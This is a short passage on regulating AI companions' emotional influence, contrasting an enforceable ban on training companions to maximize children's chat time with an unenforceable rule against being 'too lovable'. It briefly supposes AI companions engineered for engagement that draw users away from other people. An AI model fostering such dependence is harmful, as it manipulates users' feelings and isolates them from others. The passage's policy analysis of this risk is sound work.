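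Limits on AI's influence on feelings are the hardest to enforce, because the same warmth that comforts one user may keep another from seeing friends. A regulator could forbid companies to train AI companions to maximize the time children spend chatting, and check this in the companies' records. But an inspector couldn't enforce a rule against companions being too lovable. For adults, that leaves most of the decision to the user and to anyone who notices the user withdrawing from other people.
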